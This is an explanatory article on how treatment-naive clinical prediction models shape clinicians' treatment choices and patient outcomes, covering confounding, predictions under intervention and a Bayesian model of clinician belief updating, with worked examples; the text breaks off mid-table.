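# How prediction models change clinicians' treatment decisions and patient outcomes, and how the effect depends on what clinicians already believe

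## Why the same prediction can lead to opposite treatments

Clinical prediction models are formulas or machine-learning programs that use a patient's recorded characteristics to estimate an outcome, such as the chance of dying within 30 days or the expected months of survival. Hospitals mostly use them to support decisions, with software showing the estimate to a clinician, who still makes the decision. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI inside their electronic health record, up from 66% in 2023, according to the US health department's technology policy office (ASTP, 2025). ASTP defines predictive AI as any statistical or machine-learning method that classifies people or gives each of them a risk score. A model's effect on patients depends on its accuracy and on what the clinician who reads the estimate already believes.

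*2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli et al., 2026) illustrates this with a case from cancer care. A model predicts that a patient has two months to live. One clinician believes that the patients in the model's training data had received minimal treatment, and so chooses a very heavy treatment that might extend the patient's life. Another believes that those patients had received the heaviest treatment available. This clinician concludes that the patient can expect only two months even with such treatment, and chooses palliative care to avoid needless suffering. Both reason sensibly from the same prediction, but they disagree about how doctors treated the earlier patients, which they cannot determine from the prediction alone.

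Doctors may respond to a poor prognosis by treating a patient more or by treating them less. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, point out that doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, but may keep scarce ventilators for patients with a good predicted outcome. In small cell lung cancer, doctors use prognostic scores such as the Manchester score to avoid overtreating patients who are likely to do badly. Doctors may also respond differently to a high predicted risk when considering the same treatment for different patients. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of ECMO, in which a machine does the work of the lungs or heart. A high predicted risk of death may mean that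 ECMO is futile for someone with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant, but someone who has already had a transplant may benefit from it despite a high risk.

### A forecast that treatment can change

The two-month forecast is prognostic. A diagnostic model estimates whether a patient has a condition now, such as a broken bone. A prognostic model estimates what will happen later, and a clinician can intervene before then. Balcarcel and colleagues, borrowing from Yuval Noah Harari's book *Sapiens*, note that a weather forecast does not change the rain, but a forecast that oil will cost more next week can prompt buying that changes the price. Prognostic predictions in a hospital are like the oil forecast because people use them to decide what to do.

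The forecast is also treatment-naive, meaning that the treatment is not among the model's inputs. For example, a model that predicts months of survival from a patient's age and tumour size, but not chemotherapy dose, is treatment-naive. The patients in the training data were still treated, and their survival times reflect it, so every forecast depends on how doctors treated those patients, which is called the historical treatment policy. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2022) describes such a model as estimating the chance of an outcome, assuming that doctors go on treating patients as they always have.

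*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes an old pneumonia model intended to identify patients with a low risk of death, whom doctors could safely treat at home. The model assigned low risks to patients with asthma. Those patients had done well because hospitals had given them effective intensive care, so sending them home based on this prediction would have removed the care that kept their risk low.

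Let x be the patient's characteristic (such as body weight), let a be the dose of treatment, and let y be the outcome, here months of survival. A treatment-naive model estimates the average y among past patients with the same x, whatever dose they received. Let m be the average amount by which past doses exceeded the official protocol, and let e be the effect of one extra unit of dose on y. The two clinicians in the cancer example disagree about m.

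Documentation could end their disagreement. In the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, the current reporting guideline for prediction-model studies, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) ask researchers to describe any treatments that patients received and how the model's developers handled them. If the developers leave this out, the clinician has to guess. Nyberg and colleagues assume a clinician in that position, who knows the model's inputs and how many patients it learned from but has never seen the records.

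### Observing a treatment and setting it

Choosing a treatment requires a causal model, a set of equations or a diagram that specifies which variables influence which, so that one can calculate the result of an intervention. *From algorithms to action* gives a small example for early lung cancer. Older patients are less likely to get surgery and more likely to get radiotherapy, and both age and treatment influence survival. Age is therefore a confounder, a variable that affects both the treatment and the outcome. Surgical patients might outlive radiotherapy patients only because they are younger, and a comparison that ignores age would attribute the difference to surgery.

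Observing a treatment is different from setting it. Observing means looking at how patients who happened to receive a drug fared. Setting means asking how a patient would fare if a doctor gave the drug, whatever the doctor would otherwise have done. Statisticians write the first as E[y | x, a] and the second as E[y | x, do(a)], where E stands for the expected value. The two can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a drug helps. Van Geloven and colleagues apply PREDICT, a New Zealand cardiovascular model, to a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, and obtain an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Changing the medication entry to "no" lowers the estimate to 8%, but this is not a reason for her to stop the medication. Earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model does not include, probably led doctors to prescribe the drug and also raised the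 patients' risk. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so the observed difference in outcomes does estimate the drug's effect.

A treatment effect is the difference in expected outcome between two treatments. When the comparison concerns patients with given characteristics, its name is the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE:

CATE = E[y | x, do(a₁)] − E[y | x, do(a₂)]

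If each unit of chemotherapy adds half a month of life, ten extra units add five months. The clinician must judge whether five months justifies the side effects. Their treatment threshold reflects that judgement and is the smallest expected benefit at which they choose the heavier treatment. *Causal Machine Learning for Healthcare and Precision Medicine* (2022) explains that a treatment effect cannot be measured in a single patient, because a doctor who gives treatment A never sees what treatment B would have done. Estimating the effect takes data from many patients and some assumptions.

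A patient can therefore have a high risk but a small treatment effect, or the reverse. *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* (Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with diabetes. Ordinary machine learning can identify people likely to develop the disease, but a prescriber needs to know how much an antidiabetic drug would lower their risk. A prediction under intervention, which forecasts the outcome if the clinician gave a stated treatment, addresses that question directly. With a treatment-naive forecast, the clinician has to estimate the drug's effect themselves.

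### What accuracy measures leave open

Developers usually report two kinds of accuracy, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed outcome rates. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them have the outcome. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients. It is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A model can do well on one kind of accuracy and badly on the other. If it gives a 4% risk to every patient who dies and 2% to every patient who lives, its AUC is 1 even though all the patients given a 4% risk die.

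Perfect scores on both would still leave the treatment question open, and Nyberg and colleagues prove it for calibration with a small calculation. Count the dose a in units above or below the protocol, and suppose that higher outcomes are better and that

y = x + e·a + chance variation.

If past doctors gave one unit more than the protocol on average (m = 1) and each unit improves the outcome by one point (e = 1), patients with characteristic x have an average outcome of x + 1. The average is also x + 1 if past doctors gave one unit less than the protocol on average (m = −1) and each unit worsens the outcome by one point (e = −1), because (−1) × (−1) = 1. The scatter around the average is the same too. A model that predicts x + 1 is therefore perfectly calibrated in both cases, but an extra unit of the drug helps the patient in the first case and harms the same patient in the second. More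 data on x and y would not distinguish the two cases, because x and y have the same joint distribution in both. Distinguishing them requires knowledge about the treatment, either about e or about m.

### How a forecast changes a belief

A clinician who lacks that knowledge still has opinions, and probability offers a way to write them down. A prior is the set of probabilities a person assigns before seeing new information, and a posterior is the set assigned afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them. For an explanation h and new information d,

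P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d).

The updated probability of each explanation is its prior probability multiplied by the chance of seeing the information if that explanation were true, divided by the sum of these products over all explanations so that the updated probabilities add up to one.

In a second version of the cancer case from Nyberg and colleagues, the clinician initially believes that similar patients survive 6 to 12 months with treatment and that the patients in the training data were treated. A forecast of two months' survival conflicts with holding both beliefs. Some of the training patients may have gone untreated, in which case treatment may still help. Or the treatment may be less effective than the clinician thought, and withholding it might be wiser.

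In a hypothetical example, clinicians A and B both give the standard explanation an 80% probability and agree on how likely the forecast would be under each explanation. They differ only in the probabilities they give the other explanations, which both consider unlikely.

| Explanation | Chance of a two-month forecast if true | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past patients got treatment, and it works | 5% | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
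| Many past patients went untreated, and treatment works | 80% | 15% | 60% | 5% | 20% |
| Past patients got treatment, and it does little | 80% | 5% | 20% | 15% | 60% |

For A's second row, 0.15 × 0.80 is 0.12. The three products add up to 0.20, so A's updated probability for that row is 0.12 / 0.20, or 60%. The two rows in which treatment works now add up to 80% for A, down from 95%, and 40% for B, down from 85%. Suppose a treatment that works adds six months, one that does little adds none, and each clinician treats only if the expected gain is at least four months. Before the forecast, the expected gain was 5.7 months for A and 5.1 for B, so both would have treated. Afterwards A expects 4.8 months and still treats, while B expects 2.4 and stops, although both calculated correctly.

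If treatment does work, B reached the wrong conclusion because B's prior put too much weight on the wrong possibility. A prior is misaligned when its centre differs from the true value, for instance when the clinician's best guess for m is zero but past doctors exceeded the protocol by two units on average. A clinician can be very unsure about m and still have a prior centred on the true value.

Whether doctors revise their beliefs even roughly this way is an empirical question, and Nyberg and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is unrealistic for humans. They adopt it so that any harm in their simulations comes from the beliefs rather than faulty reasoning.

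### Beliefs, decisions and outcomes

A prediction model can change a clinician's beliefs, the treatment they choose and the patient's outcome, and people who evaluate these models can easily confuse the three effects. Clinician A's beliefs changed considerably, but A kept the same treatment. Since survival depends on the treatment, the forecast made no difference to that patient's survival.

A model can also change a doctor's decisions without changing the doctor's beliefs. Many hospitals include a model in their care protocol and give a more aggressive therapy to patients on one side of a score threshold, as the 2025 paper by van Amsterdam and colleagues describes. A doctor who follows the protocol may prescribe a drug differently from one day to the next while their view of it stays the same.

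The step from treatment decisions to patient outcomes is the least certain. A model that changes prescriptions does not help patients on whom the drug has no effect, and it does harm if it leads doctors to withhold the drug from patients who would have benefited. *When impact trials are not feasible* considers a hypothetical model that would prompt doctors to prescribe a drug after acute kidney injury whenever the predicted risk of death reaches 30%. Researchers can use existing records to count how often the model's advice would have differed from what doctors prescribed. This count measures how much practice might change, but not whether patients would live longer.

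A hospital that wants to know how a model will affect its patients has to work through these links in order. It first establishes what the forecast means, in particular which past treatments the forecast reflects. It can then write down what its clinicians believe and model how they would learn from the forecast. Next, it audits those beliefs for any that lead to harm, while training or documentation can still correct them. It then needs to test real clinicians, who may not update their beliefs as Bayes' rule prescribes. Finally, it measures the effect on patients, ideally by giving the model to some randomly chosen groups of clinicians and not to others.

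## Checking what the model's prediction says about treatment

Anyone assessing a prognostic model should first ask what treatment the predicted risk is based on. A 20% risk of death could be the risk if doctors gave a drug, if they withheld it, or if they went on deciding as they did in the period the training data cover. Van Geloven and colleagues call the first two "potential risks" in the 2025 *Annals of Internal Medicine* version of their paper. The difference between them is the treatment effect. Sometimes one of the two is enough for a decision. A patient whose risk is very low without treatment has little to gain from it, and a patient whose prognosis is poor even with treatment may prefer to go without.

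Most models are built from observational data, the records of ordinary care in which doctors and patients chose the treatments. Some developers include treatment as a predictor, some keep only the patients who did or did not receive it, and others ignore it. Each approach can produce a number that looks like a potential risk but isn't. Van Geloven and colleagues call the resulting errors causal blind spots.

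### Treatment as a predictor

The PREDICT model, in which blood pressure medication appeared to raise a woman's risk, takes this approach. The published paper uses a 75-year-old whose five-year risk is 15% with the medication entry at "yes" and 11% at "no". (The 11% and 8% given earlier come from a draft with a different patient profile.)

This is confounding by indication, in which the reason for prescribing a drug also affects the outcome. A "yes" for blood pressure medication partly indicates a history of high blood pressure. The 11% applies to people with similar readings whose doctors mostly saw no reason to medicate them, and stopping her pills would not make this woman one of them.

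Besides confounding, the way patients are selected can make this approach misleading. Several models fitted only to patients with a heart condition predict lower mortality for patients with obesity. Obesity is a major cause of heart problems, so heart patients without obesity are more likely to have fallen ill for some other reason, such as their genes, and that reason may be more dangerous. Gaining weight would not remove it, so the lower predicted mortality is not a reason to gain weight.

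A model can also include a consequence of the treatment. Researchers who analysed the records of more than 17 million UK adults found a lower hazard of death from COVID-19 among smokers than among non-smokers. Their model included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, so it compared smokers with non-smokers who had the same lung conditions and left out part of the harm from smoking. The researchers had warned against interpreting the result as causal, but policymakers at first took it as evidence that smoking was protective, and France nearly left smokers out of its shielding policies.

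Software that displays which inputs contributed most to a score does not solve this. Van Geloven and colleagues note that readers can just as easily mistake such "explanations" of machine-learning models for the effects of changing those inputs.

### Only treated or only untreated patients

Dropping everyone who was on the drug may not give a developer the risk without treatment. If the PREDICT developers had done this, their model would still have put the woman's risk at around 11%, because it would have learned from the same, relatively healthy people. Dropping everyone who started the drug later would add another bias, because it selects patients by something that has not yet happened when the prediction is made.

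Models fitted only to treated patients are common in intensive care and surgery. A systematic review of models for ECMO, a form of heart-lung support, found 58 studies, all of which used only patients who had received ECMO. In 11 of them, the researchers stated that their main aim was to inform the decision to start ECMO in new patients. EuroSCORE, which predicts death after cardiac surgery, was also developed using only patients who had undergone surgery, yet it was suggested as an aid in deciding whether to operate.

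A model developed only in treated patients predicts the risk with treatment for the kind of patient doctors used to select for it. If an ECMO model predicts a 60% risk of death, a doctor still does not know the risk without ECMO, which could be 65% or 95%. The 60% may also be wrong for a patient whom earlier teams would have turned down, because their reasons for doing so may not be in the model.

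### Treatment ignored

If developers leave treatment out altogether, the model estimates the risk "under current care", which mixes the two potential risks. Suppose that, among patients with the same characteristics, the treated and untreated do not differ in any other way that matters. Let R₁ be their risk with treatment, R₀ their risk without it, and s the share whom doctors treated. Then

risk under current care = s × R₁ + (1 − s) × R₀.

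Suppose a treatment lowers a risk from 30% to 10%. If doctors gave it to 90% of these patients in the training data, the model's estimate is 12%. If they gave it to 10%, the estimate is 28%. A doctor who withholds treatment because 12% looks low exposes the patient to a 30% risk. The pneumonia model went wrong in this way for patients with asthma, whose good results came from intensive hospital care.

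QRISK3, which British doctors routinely use to help decide whether to start a patient on statins, has the same problem. It estimates the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and for this decision the doctor would want to know the risk without statins. But its developers ignored statins that people started during follow-up, so someone may have a low score because similar people later took statins.

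A high predicted risk under current care is also hard to act on. It may suggest more aggressive treatment, but the model doesn't estimate what that treatment would achieve, and "current care" is often too poorly defined to tell what would count as more aggressive.

### Predictions under intervention

A prediction under intervention avoids the ambiguity by estimating E[y | x, do(a)] separately for each treatment option a. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show how much difference this makes in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*. They fitted several models of ten-year cardiovascular risk to the records of 4 million people in the UK and applied them to a hypothetical patient, Jane, who is 65 and has type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140.

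| Model | Jane's risk on blood pressure drugs | Jane's risk off them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model with the drug as a predictor | 17.68% | 15.32% |
| Drug effect fixed to trial evidence, first visit | 12.79% | 17.25% |
| Same model three months later, after the drug has lowered her blood pressure to 120 | 11.05% | 14.96% |
| Drug effect fixed, always using her blood pressure before treatment | 13.01% | 17.54% |

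The ordinary model was well calibrated, with an average gap of about 0.1 percentage points between predicted and observed risk, but it still had the drug's effect backwards. In the second row, the researchers took the drug's effect from a published overview of trials instead of estimating it from the patient records. The third row shows a subtler error. Jane's risk without the drug appears to have fallen by more than two points, although the only change is that she took the drug. The model counts the benefit twice, once through the fixed effect and again through her lower blood pressure. Entering her earlier reading of 140 at every visit removes the error.

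Sperrin and colleagues also wanted to compare drugs with changes in diet and exercise, which patient records rarely cover. They estimated how much each option would change blood pressure, weight and cholesterol, and then how much those changes would lower risk. In the version they recommend when accuracy matters most, Jane's risk is 16.88% if she changes nothing. It is 10.74% if medication brings her blood pressure to 120, 12.64% with statins, and 15.20% if a diet lowers her body mass index by five points. The researchers assume that a given fall in blood pressure lowers her risk by the same amount however she achieves it.

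All such predictions depend on assumptions. Feuerriegel and colleagues set out the standard ones:

- Consistency: the outcome in a patient's record is the one that the named treatment would produce. The treatment must be well defined, and treating one patient must not affect another's outcome.
- Positivity (or overlap): every kind of patient had some chance of getting each option. If hospitals gave intensive care to every pneumonia patient with asthma, their records cannot show how such patients do without it.
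- Unconfoundedness: the data include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Income can break this assumption if richer patients get better access to a drug and take it more reliably, and the records do not include income.

Unconfoundedness is the hardest assumption to defend because no test on the data can confirm it, and more data does not help. A missing confounder can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. When Sperrin and colleagues tried to estimate the treatment effects from their patient records, the estimates had the wrong sign, which they attribute to confounding that their variables did not capture. Their model uses effects from trials instead, so Jane's 12.79% depends on that trial evidence and on the assumption that it applies to people like her. Their main validation assumed the trial effects were correct, so it could not have revealed an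 error in them.

### Why trials help, and why they are often too small

In a randomised trial, unconfoundedness holds by design, so an ordinary prediction model fitted to the trial data, with the assigned treatment as an input, can estimate the risk under each option. Researchers can check those estimates with the usual accuracy measures. But trials have strict entry criteria, and many of the patients a hospital sees would not have qualified. When participants stop taking the drug or drop out, estimating the risk under years of continuous treatment again requires causal methods.

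The other limitation is that single trials are generally too small to model many patient characteristics at once, as van Amsterdam and colleagues point out. Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, reviewed 65 reports that used trial data to look for patients who benefit more or less than average. The 41 analyses that modelled the treatment effect directly had a median of 2,294 patients and tested a median of 17 characteristics that might change the effect. Researchers claimed to have found differences in treatment effect between patients in 31 of these analyses, and the reviewers judged 10 of those claims credible. Nine of the ten had held up in a separate group of patients.

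Recent workflows therefore use observational data but add safeguards. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) describes a workflow in which clinicians first specify one decision, at one moment, with a small number of options. The model may use only information available before that moment. Specifying the decision this way also makes confounders easier to find, since a confounder has to influence the decision and the team can ask what the doctor knew at the time. The team then estimates each patient's treatment effect as a range that allows for chance and for a chosen amount of hidden confounding. If the range includes both benefit and harm, the system makes no recommendation.

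They applied this to patients with acute heart failure who develop kidney injury in hospital, for whom doctors struggle to choose a dose of diuretics (drugs that remove fluid). The results suggest that the recommendations would improve on current practice, but this estimate comes from patient records and relies on the same assumptions as the model. Such methods can also be used more narrowly, to choose between two doses of one drug. *Using causal machine learning and real world data* describes a model for psoriatic arthritis that predicts how a patient who started on 150 mg of secukinumab would have done on 300 mg, and the reverse.

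### When an ordinary risk score is enough

There is a reasonable reply to all this. Doctors have long reserved costly or risky treatments for high-risk patients, and often this works without any estimate of individual treatment effects. If a drug lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion r, then

absolute benefit = r × R₀.

If treatment cuts every patient's risk by the same proportion, r = 25%, it lowers an untreated risk of 4% by one percentage point and an untreated risk of 20% by five, so ranking patients by untreated risk also ranks them by benefit.

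The absolute benefit of surgery for localised prostate cancer depends on the patient's risk. In two trials that Selby and colleagues include in their review, removing the prostate lowered the rate of death from the cancer by a similar proportion at every level of risk. Surgery therefore lowers 15-year mortality by only about 0.2 percentage points for the quarter of patients at lowest risk, but the benefit is substantial for patients at higher risk.

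The pattern does not always hold. Of the 31 analyses in the review that grouped trial patients by predicted risk, 23 found that benefit varied. In 13 of these, only the absolute benefit varied, which fits the reply, but in the other 10 the relative benefit appeared to vary too. It was larger for high-risk patients in five, confined to the middle of the risk range in three, and confined to the lowest-risk patients in two. In one of the last two, a study of high-dose heparin for patients in hospital with COVID-19, the 60% of patients with the lowest risk scores clearly benefited, while the 30% with the highest scores appeared to be harmed. A doctor who gave heparin to the highest-risk patients first would therefore have been treating the patients it appeared to harm. The researchers were looking for differences, so ten out of 31 is probably not the rate for trials in general.

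*Heterogeneous treatment effect of immune checkpoint inhibitors by pretreatment prognosis* (Li, Shahnam and colleagues, 2026) gives more support to the assumption of constant relative benefit. It covers ten trials of the cancer drug atezolizumab with 7,053 patients, and in nine of them it found no clear sign that the drug's relative effect depended on prognosis. The exception was a trial in advanced urothelial cancer (mostly bladder cancer), where the hazard ratio was 0.62 for patients with the best prognosis and 1.22 for those with the worst. The hazard ratio is the death rate on the drug divided by the rate in the comparison group. The 1.22 is uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect. Tests for such differences have low power, so the other nine trials do not prove that the effect was constant.

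A survival score can mislead doctors when a treatment's effect varies between patients. In an example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, patients with fast-growing lung tumours have a shorter predicted survival, so a doctor might withhold palliative radiotherapy because they seem unlikely to live long enough to benefit. But fast-growing tumours are more sensitive to radiation, so the doctor would be withholding it from the patients it helps most.

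Even if a treatment reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion, calculating its absolute benefit requires the untreated risk R₀, and most scores estimate something else. Suppose a drug halves everyone's risk, and two groups have untreated risks of 20% and 12%. If doctors treated everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, a model fitted to their outcomes without accounting for treatment will predict risks of 10% and 12%. A hospital that gives priority to higher scores will then choose the second group, where the drug would reduce risk by 6 percentage points, over the first, where it would reduce risk by 10.

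Some researchers would rank patients by predicted benefit instead. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) tests this with data from a large trial of intensive blood pressure control. Choosing patients with a predicted benefit gave an average risk reduction of 9.36 percentage points, compared with 1.65 when choosing those with a systolic pressure of 130 or more. The predictions came from a causal forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits patients into groups whose treatment effects differ. A gap this large calls for caution. Selby and colleagues found two reports that applied causal forests to the same pair of blood pressure trials, including the one Inoue used, and only one of them detected any variation in benefit.

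*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) followed 9,266 adults on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Some clinics in Washington State switched to contacting patients in order of predicted benefit from extra support, while others continued to rank by predicted risk. The switch was associated with 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 member-months. The clinics were not randomised, and some of the authors work for the company that runs the support programme and is paid out of the savings. All the patients came from the 30% at highest risk, so this is evidence for using predicted benefit to rank patients whom a risk score has already selected, not for replacing the risk score.

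An ordinary score is therefore a reasonable guide to treatment if trials have shown a steady relative benefit across risk levels, and if the score estimates the risk without that treatment. A hospital that cannot establish both may still use the score if it can first run an inexpensive trial of it, as van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest.

### Questions for the documentation

Most of what a hospital needs to ask follows from the recommendations of van Geloven and colleagues.

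1. Which decision is the model meant to inform, and what should a clinician do at a given score? *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) makes the point that the same model and threshold can lead to different outcomes, because clinicians may modify a recommendation and patients may not get the intended treatment.
2. Under which treatment does the prediction hold? "No statins for ten years" is a usable answer. "Current care" is usable only if the developers describe that care.
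3. How did past patients come to be treated, how many of them were, and in which years? The share should be available for patients at different levels of risk, since an overall figure can hide a group that nearly always got the treatment.
4. Did the developers use the treatment as a predictor, restrict the data by it, or ignore it, and what did they do about patients who started or stopped later?
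5. Whom does the training data leave out? A model fitted only to patients who had surgery cannot show what happens to those who do not.
6. When did staff record the predictors? A blood pressure reading from after the start of treatment already contains part of the treatment's effect.
7. If the model predicts the outcome under each option, where does the treatment effect come from? For trial evidence, the hospital should ask whether the participants resembled its own patients. For patient records, it should ask which confounders the developers measured and how much hidden confounding would reverse the recommendation.

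If the documentation does not answer the second and third questions, the hospital should ask the developers, who can answer them from their data.

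## Modelling what a clinician learns from a prediction

If the documentation does not describe past treatment, a clinician who uses the model has to guess it. The 2-Step Agent models a clinician in that position as a perfectly consistent reasoner who updates their beliefs about the treatment after seeing one prediction, then uses the updated beliefs to choose a treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues had already argued that wrong assumptions about past treatment could harm patients. Nyberg and colleagues express that argument in equations that can be used to calculate when the harm happens.

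### The hospital behind the model

The calculation starts from the true process that produced the hospital's records. In the main example it has three parts, which one can read as body weight, chemotherapy dose and months of survival:

- Weight x averages 80 kg, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 10 kg.
- Dose: a = 0.125x + m + chance variation, where m = 2.
- Survival: y = 12 − 0.1x + e·a + chance variation, where e = 1.

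In an example with made-up numbers, Nyberg and colleagues describe a protocol that prescribes one unit of a drug for every 8 kg of body weight, so a patient who weighs 80 kg should get 10 units. Doctors gave two units more than that on average, with a standard deviation of one unit. Each extra kilogram shortens survival by a tenth of a month, and each extra unit of the drug lengthens it by a month. Patients weighing 80 kg therefore averaged 12 units of the drug and 12 − 8 + 12 = 16 months of survival, where the first 12 is the constant in the survival equation. Nyberg and colleagues call this equation a great simplification.

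The prediction model is a straight line fitted to the weights and survival times of 1,000 past patients by ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total squared error. The model is treatment-naive, meaning that it ignores the doses. The fitted line is close to 14 + 0.025x, so heavier patients appear to live slightly longer. At any given dose they die sooner, but past doctors gave them more of the drug, and the line combines the effects of weight and dose. Its forecasts are right on average for patients of every weight, as long as doctors keep dosing as they did before.

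### What the clinician knows and has to guess

The clinician knows from the model's documentation that it is a least-squares line fitted to data from 1,000 patients, with weight as its only input. They have not seen the patients' records or the line's coefficients, and have not been told what doses those patients received. Nyberg and colleagues chose this situation because it is common in practice and provides a baseline for later comparison with better-informed clinicians.

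The clinician also has a causal model, which in the simulations has the same form as the true process. The clinician knows that the protocol is one unit per 8 kg and that each kilogram reduces the outcome by a tenth of a month, but is unsure about seven other quantities and has a prior for each. The table gives the priors of a clinician whose best guesses are all correct.

| Quantity | True value, and centre of the prior | Standard deviation of the prior |
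|---|---|---|
| Average weight of past patients (kg) | 80 | 0.1 |
| Spread of their weights (kg) | 10 | 0.1 |
| Average dose above protocol, m (units) | 2 | 1 |
| Spread of doses around that average (units) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Adjustment to baseline survival (months) | 0 | 0.01 |
| Spread of survival from other causes (months) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Effect of one unit of the drug, e (months) | 1 | 0.1 |

A misaligned clinician has the wrong centre in one of these rows, and the simulations shift one centre at a time.

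The clinician needs all these assumptions to learn anything definite. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) point out in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* that when a person does not know the process behind an AI system's output, Bayesian reasoning gives no unique answer without further assumptions about that process. The 2-Step Agent supplies these assumptions through the clinician's causal model. With a different causal model, the clinician would reach different but equally rational beliefs.

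### The first step: updating on one prediction

A patient arrives with weight x, and the software displays a predicted survival time. For every combination of values in the table, the clinician asks how likely a line fitted to 1,000 patients from such a hospital would be to give exactly this number. Bayes' rule then gives more weight to the combinations that make the number likely:

P(e, m, … | x, prediction) ∝ P(prediction | x, e, m, …) × P(x | …) × P(e, m, …)

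The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The middle factor is there because the patient's weight is slight evidence about the hospital's population.

The first factor is the hard one, because the prediction depends on 1,000 patients whom the clinician has never seen. Each has an unknown weight, dose and survival time, so a direct calculation has to average over 3,000 unknown numbers. Nyberg and colleagues prove that, for a linear model of this kind with normally distributed variation, two random numbers can replace all 3,000 without any loss of accuracy. One step of the proof puts the dose equation into the survival equation. Past patients of weight x got 0.125x + m units on average, so their average survival was

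12 − 0.1x + e(0.125x + m).

The fitted line estimates this average with some error, because 1,000 patients are only a sample. The two random numbers describe that error. Its variance is roughly

(1 + d²) × σ² / n,

where n is the number of training patients, d is the number of standard deviations between the new patient's weight and the average weight, and σ² is the variance of survival among past patients of the same weight. Here σ² is about 1, because doses varied by about one unit and each unit is worth a month.

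With a training set of 1,000 patients, the forecast's error for a patient of average weight has a standard deviation of 0.03 months, or about a day. At 100 kg it is about two days. The clinician therefore cannot attribute a surprising forecast to chance variation in the training set. They would have learned little from a single past patient's survival, which could easily be a month above or below the average. For a patient of average weight, the forecast is about as informative as the average survival of 1,000 patients of that weight, so a rational clinician who knows this should change their mind a great deal after seeing it.

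### The second step: choosing a dose

The clinician now compares two doses, 10 units and 20 units, for the new patient. They take their updated beliefs and calculate the patient's survival if they set the dose to each value. Survival at dose a is 12 − 0.1x + e·a on average, so the part that depends on weight cancels in the comparison:

CATE = E[y | x, do(20)] − E[y | x, do(10)] = 10e.

The clinician does not know e exactly, so they use the average of their updated distribution for it. They give 20 units if ten times that average is at least 5 months, and 10 units otherwise. Their belief about m affects this choice only by changing what they conclude about e.

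Without the model, the same clinician applies the same rule to their prior. If they believe that e is 1 on average, they expect ten extra months from the higher dose and give it. The model's effect on a patient is the difference between the outcomes that the two choices produce in the true process:

effect of the model = true e × (dose chosen with the model − dose chosen without it).

When the true e is 1 and there are only two doses to choose from, each patient gains ten months, loses ten months or is unaffected.

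The framework's general definition compares outcomes under the model with outcomes under the historical treatment policy, but the simulations compare the same clinician with and without the model. The two comparisons can give very different results. Past patients weighing 80 kg lived 16 months on average, but a clinician who gave all patients of that weight 20 units would raise the average to 24 months without the model. Compared with the historical policy, a model that left this clinician's decisions unchanged would still seem to add eight months. The simulations' comparison does not attribute those months to the model.

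### One number and two unknowns

At x = 80, the formula for the prediction becomes

prediction = 4 + e(10 + m).

With e = 1 and m = 2, this is 16 months. The term in brackets is the average dose that past patients of this weight received. The clinician wants to know both the drug's effect and the past dose, but can therefore learn only their product from the forecast.

If the model predicts 9.5 months, the product has to be 5.5. The table shows some pairs of values that fit equally well and the choice each pair would lead to.

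| Average past dose at 80 kg | Effect of one unit, e | Gain from 20 units instead of 10 | Dose chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 units | 1.00 months | 10.0 months | 20 |
| 10 units (protocol followed) | 0.55 months | 5.5 months | 20 |
| 11 units | 0.50 months | 5.0 months | 20 |
| 12 units | 0.46 months | 4.6 months | 10 |
| 30 units | 0.18 months | 1.8 months | 10 |

This is how the framework reproduces the case of the two oncologists who drew opposite conclusions from a two-month forecast. In the simulation, an 80 kg patient has a poor prognosis. A clinician who believes that past doctors followed the protocol (m = 0, second row of the table) chooses 20 units. One who believes that they exceeded it by 20 units (last row) chooses 10, because if past patients got three times the protocol dose and still did badly, the drug cannot be doing much.

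Most clinicians would be unsure about both quantities, so a forecast that is lower than they expected makes them lower their estimate of e, their estimate of m, or both. After the update, the two beliefs are negatively correlated, because the combinations that are still plausible have either a weak drug and high past doses or a stronger drug and lower past doses. In the simulated beliefs that Nyberg and colleagues plot, the plausible pairs lie along a downward-sloping band. Clinicians who later learn about past doses therefore also learn about the drug. A clinician who saw the 9.5-month forecast and then learned that past doctors had kept to the protocol would conclude that e is 0.55.

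Baseline survival is a third candidate. A clinician who overestimates survival without treatment by two months will read a correct forecast of 16 months as evidence that the drug is weaker than it is. With the past dose fixed at 12 units, they would conclude that e is 10/12, or 0.83, instead of 1.

### Two clinicians who differ only in certainty

This example is calculated from these equations and is not one of the paper's simulations. Clinicians C and D see the same 80 kg patient and the same forecast of 9.5 months. Both expected about 16 months, because their priors are centred on e = 1 and m = 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1 for m. They differ only in how sure they are of the drug's effect. C is quite unsure, with a standard deviation of 1 for e, and D is confident, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Before the forecast, both expected the higher dose to add ten months and would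 have given it.

| | C | D |
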